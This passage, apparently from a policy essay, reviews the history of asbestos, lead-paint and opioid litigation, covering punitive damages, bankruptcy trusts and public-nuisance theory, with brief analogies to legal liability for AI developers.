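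According to a November 1978 news report, a judge who reviewed the papers that year concluded that the industry had played down the danger partly "for fear of the promotion of lawsuits." If he was right, the threat of liability gave the companies a reason to keep quiet for decades, which was the opposite of its intended effect.

The letters had limited value as legal evidence. They concerned people who worked with raw asbestos, and one panel of judges had ruled them irrelevant to what the companies knew about insulation workers. The Fifth Circuit's *Hansen v. Johns-Manville Products Corporation* (1984) left open whether they were relevant, because Johns-Manville's former medical director, Kenneth Smith, had supplied better evidence. Smith said that he had recommended warnings on insulation as early as the 1940s and that the company had not acted on his advice. In 1976, two years before Motley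 went to Newark, he explained under oath that a label that cut sales would have "serious financial implications" (quoted in Multinational Monitor, 1987).

The jury in *Hansen* awarded a shipyard worker's widow $1.06 million in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages, although the appeals court ordered either a reduction or a new trial. In *Fischer*, the jury awarded a worker and his wife $91,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. Johns-Manville objected that the number of ordinary claims would punish it enough. The New Jersey court replied that a company that knows about a danger can estimate the compensation in advance, add it to the price and go on selling. A company unaware of the danger can't do this, so without punitive damages the knowing wrongdoer would have an advantage.

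The company also warned that early punitive awards might use up the money later victims would need. The court took this more seriously, but said it couldn't separate the effect of punitive damages from that of so many ordinary claims.

The letters probably mattered more outside the courtroom. Motley gave them to other lawyers and a *Los Angeles Times* reporter, and within months George Miller, a California congressman, featured them in hearings. The industry had been lobbying for a bill to make the government pay some workers' claims, and the bill never advanced. Reuters argues that such letters couldn't become public this way today, because judges now routinely keep discovery material confidential and a rule adopted in 2000 stops lawyers from filing most of it in court. The tobacco archive shows that documents can still come out, but Minnesota had to insist on their release in a settlement.

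### From one widow to 730,000 claimants

Early asbestos suits were expensive because each claimant needed medical evidence and proof of which products he had worked with. In 1981 a Texas trial judge tried to shorten the work by treating some questions as permanently settled by *Borel*, but the Fifth Circuit overturned his order in *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation*. Plaintiffs' lawyers found another way to cut costs, arranging mass medical screenings at or near workplaces, filing hundreds of claims together and negotiating a price for the whole group. Some companies reportedly paid a few hundred dollars on almost any claim because fighting it would have cost more. R.J. Reynolds staff had feared this when they argued against settling even one smoker's case.

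In *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), the research organization RAND estimated that about 730,000 people had filed claims by the end of 2002, against at least 8,400 companies and other organizations. Defendants and their insurers had spent about $70 billion.

| Where the $70 billion went | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants' and insurers' legal costs | $21 billion | 31% |
| Claimants' lawyers and other legal costs | $19 billion | 27% |
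| Claimants | $30 billion | 42% |

The claimants' share averages about $41,000 per person, although individual payments varied enormously. The figures are estimates because there is no national register of claims and RAND relied partly on confidential data from both sides.

### Manville and the trusts

Manville, formerly Johns-Manville, was the lead defendant in the litigation when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982. It filed under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises a plan to pay its creditors. The filing halted the suits against it, which numbered more than 11,000 by the New Jersey court's count. Manville's plan set up a trust to pay present and future victims, and Congress later changed the law to make such trusts easier to create. A company that completes the process can send all its asbestos claims to a trust and carry on without them. Opioid manufacturers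 later turned to bankruptcy too.

Victims had to share whatever the Manville Trust held. According to EHS Today's *Cost of Asbestos Claims Now Tops $54 Billion*, the trust at one point was paying 5 percent of each claim's value, or $10,000 on a $200,000 claim, to save money for people who hadn't yet fallen ill. Deborah Hensler, who coauthored the RAND research, said these low payments pushed claimants to look for other companies to sue. Joint liability made those companies worth suing even if they had caused little of the asbestos exposure.

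Twice in the 1990s, companies and leading claimants' lawyers negotiated class settlements that would also have covered future victims. The Supreme Court rejected both. Claims then surged. Major defendants that had received 10,000 to 20,000 claims a year in the early 1990s were receiving three to five times as many by 2000. RAND counted 19 asbestos bankruptcies in the 1980s, 17 in the 1990s and 36 between 2000 and mid-2004. By then the defendants came from 75 of the 83 industries in the government's classification, and many claimants had worked in places such as food or paper plants, where asbestos was in the air but workers didn't usually handle it.

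RAND doubts that the later suits deterred anyone. A company has no reason to behave better if it expects to pay however it behaves. The bankruptcies also hurt people who had no part in the companies' decisions. One study that RAND cites estimated that the bankruptcies eliminated 52,000 to 60,000 jobs.

### What the insurers did

A liability policy typically covers injuries that occur while the policy is in force. That rule is easy to apply when someone falls from a broken ladder, but asbestos fibers stay in the lungs and may do damage for decades before anyone notices. Insurers and manufacturers fought over whether to apply the policies from the years of exposure, the policy in force at diagnosis, or every policy from first exposure to diagnosis. Johns-Manville was insuring itself against injuries that arose after 1976, so a great deal of money depended on when an injury was considered to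 have occurred. In 1981, a federal appeals court in Washington held in *Keene v. Insurance Company of North America* that every policy from first exposure to diagnosis applied, but other courts ruled differently.

The American Academy of Actuaries (2003) told Congress that US insurers and reinsurers had paid about $22 billion on asbestos claims. Insurers couldn't rewrite existing policies, but in the mid-1980s they began to exclude asbestos from new ones. A company that kept using asbestos then had to carry the risk itself, which gave it a strong reason to stop even without a court order. But by the time the exclusions began, American industry had already given up most of its asbestos. AI developers' insurers may face a similar choice about which risks to exclude.

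### Why Americans stopped using asbestos

American asbestos consumption peaked around 1973, the year of the *Borel* ruling, but the ruling can't have caused the peak. Only a handful of suits existed at the time, and public pressure on the industry had been building for years.

| Year | Science, publicity and regulation | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Irving Selikoff and colleagues report signs of asbestosis in almost half of 1,522 insulation workers | |
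| 1969 | | Borel sues |
| 1970 | Newspapers report on workers who fell ill after spraying asbestos on new buildings | |
| 1971–72 | Federal government sets and then tightens limits on asbestos dust in workplaces | |
| 1973 | Consumption peaks around this year | *Borel* upheld; a handful of suits |
| 1978 | Congress holds hearings | Simpson letters emerge; over 1,000 suits |
| 1982 | | Manville files for bankruptcy |
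| 1986 | | Over 30,000 suits filed to date |

Health PAC Bulletin's *Your Job or Your Life* (1973) credits the newspaper stories with the bans on asbestos spraying in New York, Boston and Chicago. In a talk on Union Carbide's asbestos, Myers (1974) complained that unfair publicity had grown after two federal agencies singled out asbestos as a hazard. Substitutes were also appearing. Johns-Manville told the court in *Hansen* that in 1971 it had developed an asbestos-free replacement for its insulation. Reuters lists new workplace safety rules among the results of the Simpson letters, but the federal government was already limiting asbestos dust in workplaces in 1971, seven years before Motley found the letters.

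By 1980, according to the US Geological Survey, asbestos consumption had fallen to less than half its peak. Litigation can explain little of why consumption began to fall and probably only a modest part of the decline up to 1980, but it may explain more of the later decline. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a phased ban on most asbestos products. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, which had also decided *Borel*, struck down most of the ban because the agency hadn't shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. Asbestos therefore remained legal for many uses, but manufacturers kept abandoning it until they used very little. Fear of lawsuits may have been one reason, but cheaper substitutes and tighter workplace limits also discouraged its use, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

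The lawsuits never produced a ban. EWG's *Asbestos Think Again*, a campaign page from the later debate over a national compensation fund, still called for one. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported, and gave some users years to switch. Industry groups challenged the rule in court. In 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the ban but dropped that plan within weeks. The court challenge was still pending that summer.

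### Why liability was so destructive

Calhoun (1988) calls injuries "insidious" when their symptoms are hard to connect to a cause, as with a lung cancer that might have come from something else. Asbestosis and most lung cancers develop slowly enough to raise this problem. Mesothelioma was different because asbestos was its only known cause, so a diagnosis was enough to establish what a smoker and a cigarette company could dispute for months. Workers could often name their employers and the brands they had handled, and under joint liability they did not have to prove whose fibers had harmed them. One estimate put the number of exposed workers at 27.5 million.

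The delay between exposure and illness, often around 40 years, made the liability both ruinous and ineffective as a deterrent. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a company needs only about $142,000 today to cover a $1 million claim due in 40 years:

$1,000,000 ÷ 1.05^40 ≈ $142,000

An executive who kept quiet about the dangers of asbestos in 1935 would probably have retired before the company had to pay damages. By then, the company couldn't escape liability by leaving the business, because it owed the money for insulation it had sold decades earlier. Bankruptcy in the 1980s was mainly a penalty for those old sales, whether or not the company still made anything dangerous.

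Critics object, with some justification, that much of the money went to people who weren't sick. Claims for conditions other than cancer rose from about 80 percent of new claims in the 1980s to more than 90 percent by the late 1990s, and RAND found some evidence that most of these claimants could still carry on their daily lives normally. The lawyers' mass screenings helped find these claimants. Paying them left less for people with cancer, who had to accept the same reduced percentage from the trusts.

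Companies paid far more for a mesothelioma case than for scarring without symptoms, so the number of claims doesn't show where the money went. The law also pushed healthy people to file. In many states, someone whose X-ray showed scarring had to sue within a year or two or lose the right, and some states allowed only one suit, even if cancer followed later. Courts could fix this by letting people register a claim and wait to pursue it, as judges in Massachusetts, Chicago and Baltimore began doing in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

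## Lead paint and public-nuisance suits after the ban

Rhode Island and a group of California cities and counties sued the makers of lead pigment about 20 years after lead paint left the market. The paint industry adopted a voluntary limit on lead in interior paint in the 1950s. In 1971 Congress passed a law aimed at removing lead paint from federally owned and financed housing, and in 1978 the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission banned house paint with more than 0.06 percent lead. Rhode Island sued in October 1999, and Santa Clara County began the California case the next year. By then the companies had no lead paint sales left for a court to restrain, so the governments asked them to pay for cleaning up old houses.

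Children still swallowed chips of the old paint or breathed its dust, and even low levels of lead can cause permanent learning disabilities. *State v. Lead Industries, Ass'n, Inc* (Williams, Flaherty and colleagues, 2008), a Rhode Island supreme court decision, cites testimony that lead paint poisoned at least 37,363 children in the state between 1993 and 2004.

### Whose pigment was on the wall?

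In an ordinary product liability case, the injured person has to show which company made the product that caused the injury. Asbestos workers could often do this because they remembered the brands they had handled, but a child poisoned by old lead paint usually can't. Steven Thomas, who was born in 1990, swallowed lead paint in Wisconsin houses built between 1900 and 1905. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Thomas v. Mallett*, many companies had made lead pigment, their products were much alike, and records for the houses were lacking.

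One answer is market-share liability, under which a company that made 20 percent of the pigment would pay 20 percent of the child's damages. California's supreme court had adopted this theory, but Rhode Island's rejected it in 1991. Wisconsin had a related rule called risk contribution, which came from a 1984 case against the drug company Eli Lilly. In July 2005 the state's supreme court voted four to two to extend it to lead pigment. The majority opinion in *Thomas Ex Rel. Gramling v. Mallett* (Butler, 2005) let Thomas sue seven manufacturers without showing whose pigment he had swallowed, and required the companies to disprove key parts of the case.

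A lower court had seen no need to extend liability to the pigment manufacturers, since Thomas already had a remedy against his landlords. One of them had settled for $320,000, according to Coatings World's *WI Court Says Teen Can Sue Paint* (2005). Thomas replied that making and promoting a toxic pigment was a separate wrong. The dissenting justices, quoted in National Review, objected that companies could be liable for "a product they may or may not have produced."

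Both sides had a point. Under the ordinary rule, companies that sell the same dangerous product can escape liability because there are many of them. Without that rule, a company might have to prove a century later that it wasn't selling pigment when somebody painted the house, with records no better than the child's.

The exception produced little in practice. The Wisconsin legislature abolished it for lead paint cases in 2011. The Wisconsin Civil Justice Council's *Special Session Legal Reforms Fact Sheet* (2011), a business lobby's summary of the bill, called it a response to *Thomas*. Legislators tried to make the law retroactive, but according to Hamilton Consulting, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that this would violate the state's constitution, so people who had sued in time could continue. Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution”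 Theory* (2021) counts about 170 suits. Three went to trial in 2019 and resulted in a $6 million judgment against three companies. In 2021 the Seventh Circuit reversed the judgment, clearing one company and ordering a new trial for the other two.

### Rhode Island's verdict and its reversal

Rhode Island sued for public nuisance to avoid having to prove which company had made the pigment in each house. It argued that all the lead pigment in buildings across the state together formed a single harm to the public. The trial judge agreed that the state did not need that proof and had to show only that each company's activities had been a substantial factor in creating the overall problem. He excluded evidence about individual properties as irrelevant.

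Rhode Island's first trial ended with a deadlocked jury after seven weeks. Before the second, the state permanently dropped its remaining claims for negligence, strict liability and misrepresentation, and argued that a judge alone should decide the nuisance claim. The judge gave the companies a jury anyway. DuPont had settled, leaving four defendants. The trial lasted four months, longer than any previous civil jury trial in the state. In February 2006 the jury found that NL Industries, Sherwin-Williams and Millennium had to abate the nuisance, and cleared Atlantic Richfield. It was the first American jury to hold pigment manufacturers liable for a public nuisance. Simpson Thacher's *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc* (2008) reports estimates that the clean-up would cost more than $2 billion.

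In July 2008 the state's supreme court reversed the verdict 4–0. It held that the judge should have dismissed the nuisance claim at the outset because the state had failed to allege two things that a public nuisance requires.

The first was interference with a public right. The justices said this means a right to something the whole community shares and can't divide up, such as air, water or public roads. They used an example from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Pollution that stops 50 or 100 landowners along a stream from using the water injures each of them privately, but pollution that closes a public beach or kills the fish in a navigable stream interferes with a right everybody shares. On this view, a child's right not to be poisoned at home is an individual right, even if thousands of children are poisoned.

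The state also had to show that the companies controlled the pigment when it caused harm, but they had given up control when they sold it. The court tied this requirement to abatement, the usual remedy. A landlord can strip or cover a wall, but a company that sold pigment in 1940 has no right to enter the building. In 2002, while the suit was under way, Rhode Island's legislature had required landlords to correct lead hazards in rental housing built before 1978. The justices considered it significant that the legislature had not authorized nuisance suits against manufacturers.

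This reasoning is stronger against an order to do the work than against an order to pay for it. A company that can't enter a house can still pay a contractor, much as Kendrick's truck driver can warn other drivers about a trailer he can't move. When New Jersey's high court rejected nuisance claims over lead paint in 2007, its chief justice made a similar argument in dissent, saying that helping to create the nuisance should be enough to make a company liable. Even under Rhode Island's strict rule, a company that still runs its product would have a weaker defense, which may help California's nuisance claim against OpenAI.

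The Rhode Island court said that the state should have sued under product liability law instead. But the state had already given up those claims, and they would have been very hard to win because the court refused to accept market-share liability. According to Goodwin's *Rhode Island High Court Rejects State’s Public Nuisance Claim* (2008), the court also set guidelines for attorneys general who hire private lawyers for a contingency fee, as Rhode Island had done.

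Meanwhile, the share of Rhode Island children under six with lead poisoning fell from 20.5 percent in 1995 to 5 percent in 2004, two years before the verdict. The state had been screening children's blood and educating parents under a 1991 law, and its former health director agreed at trial that the result was a "public health success story." Local campaigners such as Providence's Childhood Lead Action Project had been pressing for safer housing since the early 1990s. The figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the state's programs, but the clean-up order could not have caused it, since no company ever had to obey the order.

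### The California judgment

California's case began much like Rhode Island's but ended with the companies paying. Santa Clara County led a group of ten cities and counties in the suit. In 2014 a judge, hearing the case without a jury, ordered NL Industries, Sherwin-Williams and ConAgra to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead hazards from homes. NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams had also lost before the Rhode Island jury.

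According to Mondaq's *CA Appellate Court Upholds Most Significant Portions of $1.15B Abatement Judgment*, the courts based liability on findings that the companies or their predecessors had promoted white lead for interior house paint in the decades before 1950 with actual knowledge that this use was hazardous. A company that had sold pigment without promoting it for interior use, or without knowing of the danger, would have had a good defense.

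In November 2017 the California Court of Appeal upheld most of the judgment. It held that something can be a public nuisance even if no statute or regulation makes it unlawful. But it found too little evidence that the companies' promotion had put lead into homes built after 1950, so it excluded those homes from the judgment and sent the case back for the judge to recalculate the fund (Justia, *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co*, 2017).

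California's supreme court refused to hear the companies' appeal in February 2018 (Neltner, 2017, update). The companies then turned to the U.S. Supreme Court. ConAgra's petition (2018) listed the First Amendment among the provisions at stake, an understandable objection when liability depends on advertising. The Court declined to take the case. In 2019 the companies settled for $305 million, a little over a quarter of the original order, partly because the order no longer covered the newer homes.

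### Why the two courts disagreed

The two states had similar houses, similar injuries and some of the same defendants, but their courts disagreed about what the nuisance was.

| | Rhode Island, 2008 | California, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What the companies had to answer for | Lead pigment present in buildings | Promoting lead paint for home interiors while knowing the danger |
| Who must be affected | The whole community, through a shared resource such as air or water | Under the state's statute, a community or "any considerable number of persons" |
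| Control | Required when the harm occurs | Not required if the company helped create the hazard |
| Legislation | Put the duty on landlords | Not needed for a court to find a nuisance |
| Outcome | Verdict reversed | Judgment upheld for homes built before 1951 |

If the nuisance is the paint now on a wall, the landlord is the natural defendant, but if it is a hazard the companies created through their advertising, their loss of control over the paint matters much less, because they fully controlled the advertisements. California's statute also helped the plaintiffs. Its definition of a nuisance, which Kendrick quotes, covers anything "injurious to health," and it measures a public nuisance largely by how many people are affected, whereas Rhode Island's justices had insisted that the number of people affected could never be enough on its own.

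California was the exception, as appeals courts in New Jersey, Missouri and Illinois had also rejected nuisance claims over lead paint. Missouri's supreme court did so because St. Louis couldn't identify whose products were in its buildings. A national industry could therefore lose in one state, pay a settlement there and owe nothing in most others.

### Old minutes and expert witnesses

Because California focused on what the companies knew, their old records were crucial. Trade-association papers were especially useful because they could show what many competitors had been told at the same time. Most pigment manufacturers joined the Lead Industries Association, whose board discussed lead poisoning in December 1930. The minutes refer to a newspaper report that children were being poisoned more often by chewing paint on toys, cradles and woodwork.

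The Rhode Island justices thought the minutes implied doubt about the extent of the problem, but also showed that the industry was beginning to recognize it. The minutes are less damning than the asbestos executives' letters about keeping quiet. Sherwin-Williams left the association in 1947 and NL stayed until 1982, so each company could also dispute what it had known in a particular year.

Everyone at the 1930 meeting was almost certainly dead by the time Rhode Island sued, so others had to explain the records. The state called expert witnesses who testified about the history of lead pigment use, its effect on the state's children and what the companies had done. Historians had the unusual task of helping a court decide what a company knew 70 years earlier, in a case where an ambiguous sentence in a set of minutes could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

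The historical evidence did not affect the Rhode Island appeal, because the court held that no facts could have supported the claim, but it probably decided the California case. It could also help people who sue elsewhere. A commentator in Mondaq's *Landmark Lead Paint Abatement Case Decided in California* thought a similar ruling would be much harder to get in his own jurisdiction, but possible now that the Californians had "dug out all the evidence."

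### How far nuisance law should stretch

Critics think these suits are product liability cases without the usual safeguards. The law firm Morris Manning & Martin describes the nuisance theory as an attempt to get around the requirements of an ordinary product claim, particularly identifying the manufacturer. Donald Gifford, a law professor whose work the Rhode Island court relied on, distinguishes a public right from the public interest. Good housing and medical care are in the public interest, but bad housing or medical care is not grounds for a nuisance suit.

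The critics also fear that the theory has no natural limit. The Rhode Island justices borrowed an example from an Illinois gun case: if people have a public right to be safe from others' misuse of lawful products, a city could sue phone manufacturers over distracted drivers. In 2020 the American Law Institute, which writes the *Restatements*, sided with the critics. It excluded claims over products from its account of public nuisance and said product liability law suited them better. Oklahoma's supreme court reasoned similarly in 2021 when it overturned an opioid judgment.

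Kendrick, the leading defender of these suits in this dispute, challenges the critics' history, including the Rhode Island court's statement that nobody had ever applied public nuisance to products. In the 1660s the English writer William Sheppard's list of common nuisances included butchers, bakers, brewers and apothecaries who sold products unfit for human consumption. A century later William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* shaped American law, listed making and selling fireworks as a common nuisance. He also said that conduct such as an offensive trade could injure a private person and the public at once, which is hard to reconcile with a strict division between private and public rights.

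Her evidence refutes the claim that nuisance law never covered products. It gives less support to the lead suits, and she concedes that Sheppard's list would not explicitly support a claim over lead paint. A court could order a baker to stop selling bad bread, but the pigment companies had stopped selling their product decades before they were sued. The older cases are therefore a better precedent for restraining a product that is still on sale than for making companies pay for one that isn't.

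The fear of limitless liability also looks overstated. Most nuisance suits over products fail, and California required both promotion and actual knowledge, which would protect many manufacturers of phones or cars. Thomas Merrill, another law professor, raises a more serious objection. He argues that public nuisance is a form of public enforcement, closer to criminal law than to tort, so legislatures should decide what it covers. He would have courts read broad nuisance statutes as covering only what people understood to be a nuisance when the statutes were passed. That would keep judges from making policy, but it would also prevent them from applying the law to dangers that legislators had not yet thought of.

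An English court heard a case about that kind of danger in 1752. A man had opened a "hospital" where people could catch smallpox on purpose to become immune, and a neighbor who feared catching it asked for an injunction. The court held that a private person couldn't sue in his own name to stop a public nuisance, but the attorney general could.

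## Opioids and the limits of public nuisance

Jackie Burton, a 28-year-old mother of two from southern Ohio, died of an overdose of the painkiller OxyContin in April 1999. Two years later a suit over her death became the first of many against Purdue Pharma, the drug's maker. The plaintiffs gave up after eighteen months.

The FDA approved OxyContin in late 1995. Its active ingredient, oxycodone, is about twice as strong as morphine. The tablet releases the drug slowly, so a single pill can hold a much larger dose than older painkillers. The FDA let Purdue claim that slow release was "believed to reduce" the drug's appeal to abusers, although no clinical trial had tested this. Users soon found they could crush a tablet and snort or inject the whole dose at once. OxyContin sales rose from $45 million in 1996 to $1.5 billion in 2002.

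### Why patients lost

Patients and their families filed more than 1,400 suits between 2001 and early 2007, by Engstrom and Rabin's count. Like the cigarette companies, Purdue blamed the people suing it. Selling a prescription drug also gave it other defenses. FDA approval made it hard to call the design defective. Under the learned-intermediary rule, a drug company that has adequately warned the doctor usually has no further duty to warn the patient. A patient who got past that rule still had to show that a better warning would have changed the doctor's mind, and several doctors testified that it wouldn't have.

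Some courts also refuse to compensate people for harm that results from their own crimes, which ruled out claims by many patients who had obtained or used the drug illegally. Purdue opened one brief to Ohio's supreme court by calling the woman suing it a convicted felon with a history of forging prescriptions. Addicted people do forge prescriptions, so the injury itself could become a reason to deny the claim. Class actions failed too, because each patient had a different doctor and a different history. In December 2003 Purdue advertised its record in these lawsuits with a press release headed "65-0."

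Purdue did pay one large group of plaintiffs, settling in 2007 with about 5,000 clients of a New York law firm for $75 million, an average of $15,000 each before fees. The firm had spent millions of dollars, obtained millions of pages of documents and questioned dozens of witnesses under oath. It was also lucky that prosecutors were investigating Purdue at the same time. The settlement was confidential, so it did little to help other plaintiffs.

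### The 2007 guilty plea

That investigation took six years. In May 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to a felony, admitting that it had falsely promoted OxyContin as less addictive and less likely to be abused than rival painkillers, with intent to defraud or mislead. It agreed to pay more than $600 million. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors and owed more than $34 million, which the company paid for them.

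The lead prosecutor told the Senate that the $600 million came to 90 percent of Purdue's profit on OxyContin during the period of the offense. At that rate, even a company certain of being caught would have kept a tenth of the profit. OxyContin sales reached almost $3 billion in 2009, two years after the plea.

The same month, Purdue settled with 26 states and the District of Columbia for $19.5 million, or about $720,000 each. It promised not to misrepresent the drug's potential for abuse and to run a program to detect diversion, the movement of prescribed drugs to people without a prescription. In *The Public Health Value of Opioid Litigation* (2020), a mostly favorable assessment of these cases, Haffajee calls the payment paltry and notes that later suits accused Purdue of continuing to do what it had promised to stop. A campaigner would ask for conduct terms like these, but they depended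 on somebody checking that Purdue kept to them.

Kentucky sued separately and settled in 2015 for $24 million. Its agreement required the attorney general to destroy the Purdue documents he held, the reverse of what Minnesota had insisted on with tobacco. Terry's *The Opioid Litigation Unicorn* quotes the journalist Barry Meier, who thinks the secrecy of the early settlements let a containable crisis grow into a catastrophe.

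### Thousands of suits before one judge

The suits that eventually led to large payments began in 2014, and governments brought nearly all of them. Purdue had made only about 3 percent of the opioids prescribed between 2006 and 2012, so the governments also sued other manufacturers, the pharmacy chains, and McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, which together distribute about 85 percent of the country's drugs. Federal law already required distributors to guard against diversion and report suspicious orders, and the governments argued that the distributors had shipped enormous quantities anyway.

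As Rhode Island had done with lead paint, the governments used public nuisance law to sue over the overall harm. When defendants in the federal cases asked them to identify the prescriptions that deceptive marketing had caused, the governments declined and said the marketing had influenced every opioid prescription in the area.

They also had reason to think regulators weren't doing their job. Haffajee reports that federal civil cases against drug wholesalers fell from 131 in 2011 to 40 in 2014. In 2016, after the industry spent $102 million on lobbying, Congress took away some of the Drug Enforcement Administration's power to freeze suspicious shipments.

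In December 2017 a panel of federal judges sent the federal suits to Judge Dan Polster in Cleveland. He told the lawyers at an early hearing that the other branches of government had "punted," and that he wanted "to do something meaningful to abate this crisis, and to do it in 2018." By 2020, about 2,700 suits by cities, counties, tribes and hospitals had reached his court. State attorneys general mostly sued in their own state courts, and by mid-2019 every state except Nebraska had sued.

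Polster could not try 2,700 cases, so he chose a few for test trials, whose results everybody would then use to estimate what the rest were worth. The first test trial, for Ohio's Summit and Cuyahoga counties, was due to open in October 2019. At the last moment, the three distributors and the manufacturer Teva settled for $260 million. If all 2,700 plaintiffs had received as much as those two did on average, the bill would have been

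2,700 × $130 million = $351 billion

The two counties include Akron and Cleveland and are far larger than most of the other plaintiffs, so the real exposure was much smaller. But even a tenth of that figure is $35 billion, and a jury might have awarded the counties more than they settled for.

The governments also had the Drug Enforcement Administration's records of opioid shipments. The Justice Department at first released only part of the data and insisted on confidentiality, and Polster refused to let journalists see it. In a 2019 *South Carolina Law Review* article, Terry complained that the litigation had revealed little about the companies. Later that year an appeals court overturned Polster's refusal, and the *Washington Post* reported that the companies had supplied 76 billion pills between 2006 and 2012, or about 36 a year for every person in the country.

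Companies will pay far more for a settlement that ends every claim than for one that leaves other counties free to sue. Polster tried to make such a settlement possible by approving a "negotiation class" that would have bound cities and counties that had not yet sued, but in 2020 an appeals court ruled that the federal rules didn't allow it. The national settlements instead paid a state more if its cities and counties signed up. Some of the companies had asked for Polster's removal because of his interest in reaching a settlement, but they lost.

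### Trials, appeals and settlements

Very few opioid cases reached a judgment, and the plaintiffs who won at trial had trouble keeping what they won.

| Where | Defendants | At trial | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Johnson & Johnson | $465 million (2019) | State supreme court reversed in 2021 |
| Lake and Trumbull counties, Ohio | CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | $650.6 million (2022) | Ohio Supreme Court rejected the legal theory in 2024 |
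| Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia | The three big distributors | Judge cleared them (2022) | Federal appeals court revived the case in 2025 |

Oklahoma had also sued Purdue and Teva, but they settled before trial for $270 million and $85 million. A judge sitting without a jury found that Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing had caused addiction and overdose deaths. He ordered the company to pay $572 million, then reduced the award to $465 million to correct an arithmetic error he had made. In 2021 the state's supreme court held that nuisance law doesn't cover the making, marketing and selling of lawful products, in part because the company no longer controlled the pills after selling them. Johnson & Johnson therefore owed nothing under the judgment, but Purdue and Teva had already paid to settle claims based on the theory the court rejected.

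The Ohio counties lost for a different reason, which was that a state statute barred their claim. A jury had found that the pharmacy chains helped create a public nuisance by dispensing opioids without adequate controls, and Polster set the amount they owed. A federal appeals court then asked the Ohio Supreme Court whether state law allowed the claim. The Ohio court answered that the legislature had abolished public nuisance claims over the sale of products, including those seeking abatement rather than damages, when it amended the state's product liability statute. A court could accept Kendrick's entire history of public nuisance and still have to reach that result under the statute.

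In West Virginia, the trial judge held that nuisance law didn't cover opioid distribution, and that doctors prescribing in good faith had determined how many pills the distributors shipped. An appeals court has reopened the case, so state and federal judges still disagree about the nuisance theory. But no appeals court has upheld a large judgment in any of the three cases.

The companies settled anyway. Johnson & Johnson and the three distributors announced their $26 billion national settlement in July 2021 and went ahead with it in early 2022, even though Johnson & Johnson had since won in Oklahoma. In late 2022, two years before the Ohio ruling, the pharmacy chains agreed to pay more than $13 billion.

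This makes sense if a company cares about the size of its possible losses as well as its chance of winning. Suppose it faces claims of $100 billion and thinks it has an 80 percent chance of defeating them on appeal. Its expected loss is still $20 billion, so a settlement of $10 billion spread over 15 years is cheap and removes the possibility of ruin. A victory in Oklahoma doesn't reduce the company's exposure much, because it decides the law of only one state.

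A state that asks a court to restrain an AI developer would be in a weaker position if it had to rely on a doubtful nuisance claim. It might get money from the claim, as the opioid plaintiffs did. But an order would have to survive an appeal, and a company has less reason to settle if it must give up the business it most wants to pursue. Johnson & Johnson, by contrast, earned most of its money from products other than opioids.

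### What the settlements required

*Initial stakeholder perceptions around opioid settlement funds in Pennsylvania* puts the total value of opioid settlements at $55.2 billion, with more expected. Johnson & Johnson's share of the national settlement was $5 billion, according to *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans*. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the crisis cost the country $504 billion in 2015 alone, including a dollar value for the lives lost. All the settlements together would cover about 11 percent of that year's cost. They equal almost seven years of American prescription opioid sales at their peak of about $8 billion a year.

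The states had seen how much tobacco money went to unrelated purposes, so they wrote tighter spending rules this time. Of Purdue's $270 million, $102.5 million went to an addiction center at Oklahoma State University and $12.5 million went to cities and counties to deal with opioid harms. The $26 billion settlement required governments to spend at least 85 percent of their money on abatement. By contrast, West Virginia had spent part of a 2004 settlement with Purdue on a fitness center at its state police academy.

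Several of the early settlements limited marketing. Others required distributors and pharmacies to suspend shipments or sales in areas they had oversupplied, track their orders and report suspicious ones. The national agreement went further and made the three distributors pool their shipment data through an independent clearinghouse. Before that, a pharmacy could divide its orders among the three companies so that none of them saw the total. A distributor that tightened its controls alone would mostly have sent its worst customers to a competitor, so suing the whole industry at once produced a safeguard that a suit against one company could not.

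Johnson & Johnson promised to stop selling opioids and lobbying about them for ten years, but it had already stopped selling them in the United States in 2020. Purdue announced in 2018 that it would no longer promote opioids to doctors, well before any court banned it from promoting them. The companies may have changed because of the suits, as Haffajee thinks, but by then the products were also earning less and attracting a lot of hostility.

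The suits also made the companies' internal documents public. Since 2021, the University of California, San Francisco and Johns Hopkins University have run a public archive of opioid industry documents, modeled on the tobacco industry archive. Purdue and its owners must add more than 30 million documents under the settlement that ended the company.

### Purdue's bankruptcy and the Sackler name

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, which halted the suits against it. The Sackler family, which owned the company, did not file but wanted similar protection. Under a 2021 plan, the family would have paid $4.3 billion over nine years and received a lifetime legal shield, even against people who had never agreed to give up their claims. Eight states, the District of Columbia and an arm of the Justice Department appealed, and a federal judge threw the plan out in December 2021 (Connecticut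 Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today*, 2026).

The family raised its offer to as much as $6 billion, the objecting states dropped their opposition, and a higher court approved the deal, but the Justice Department continued to oppose it. In June 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a bankruptcy court cannot extinguish claims against people who aren't bankrupt unless the claimants consent. Judges are still working out what this means for other companies, according to Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event*.

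The replacement plan is worth $7.4 billion and shields the Sacklers only from claimants who agree. ABC Color's *La farmacéutica Purdue Pharma cierra tras resolver demanda por la crisis* (2026) reports that a federal judge approved it in November 2025. Purdue is contributing about $900 million and the family about $6.5 billion, which is about 50 percent more than the family's share in 2021. The states gained by refusing the first plan, but victims, who are to share $865 million, waited almost five more years as a result. Finance News Network's *Purdue Pharma Re-emerges as Nonprofit Entity* mentions a Reuters review of court filings in which many victims were frustrated by the obstacles to getting paid.

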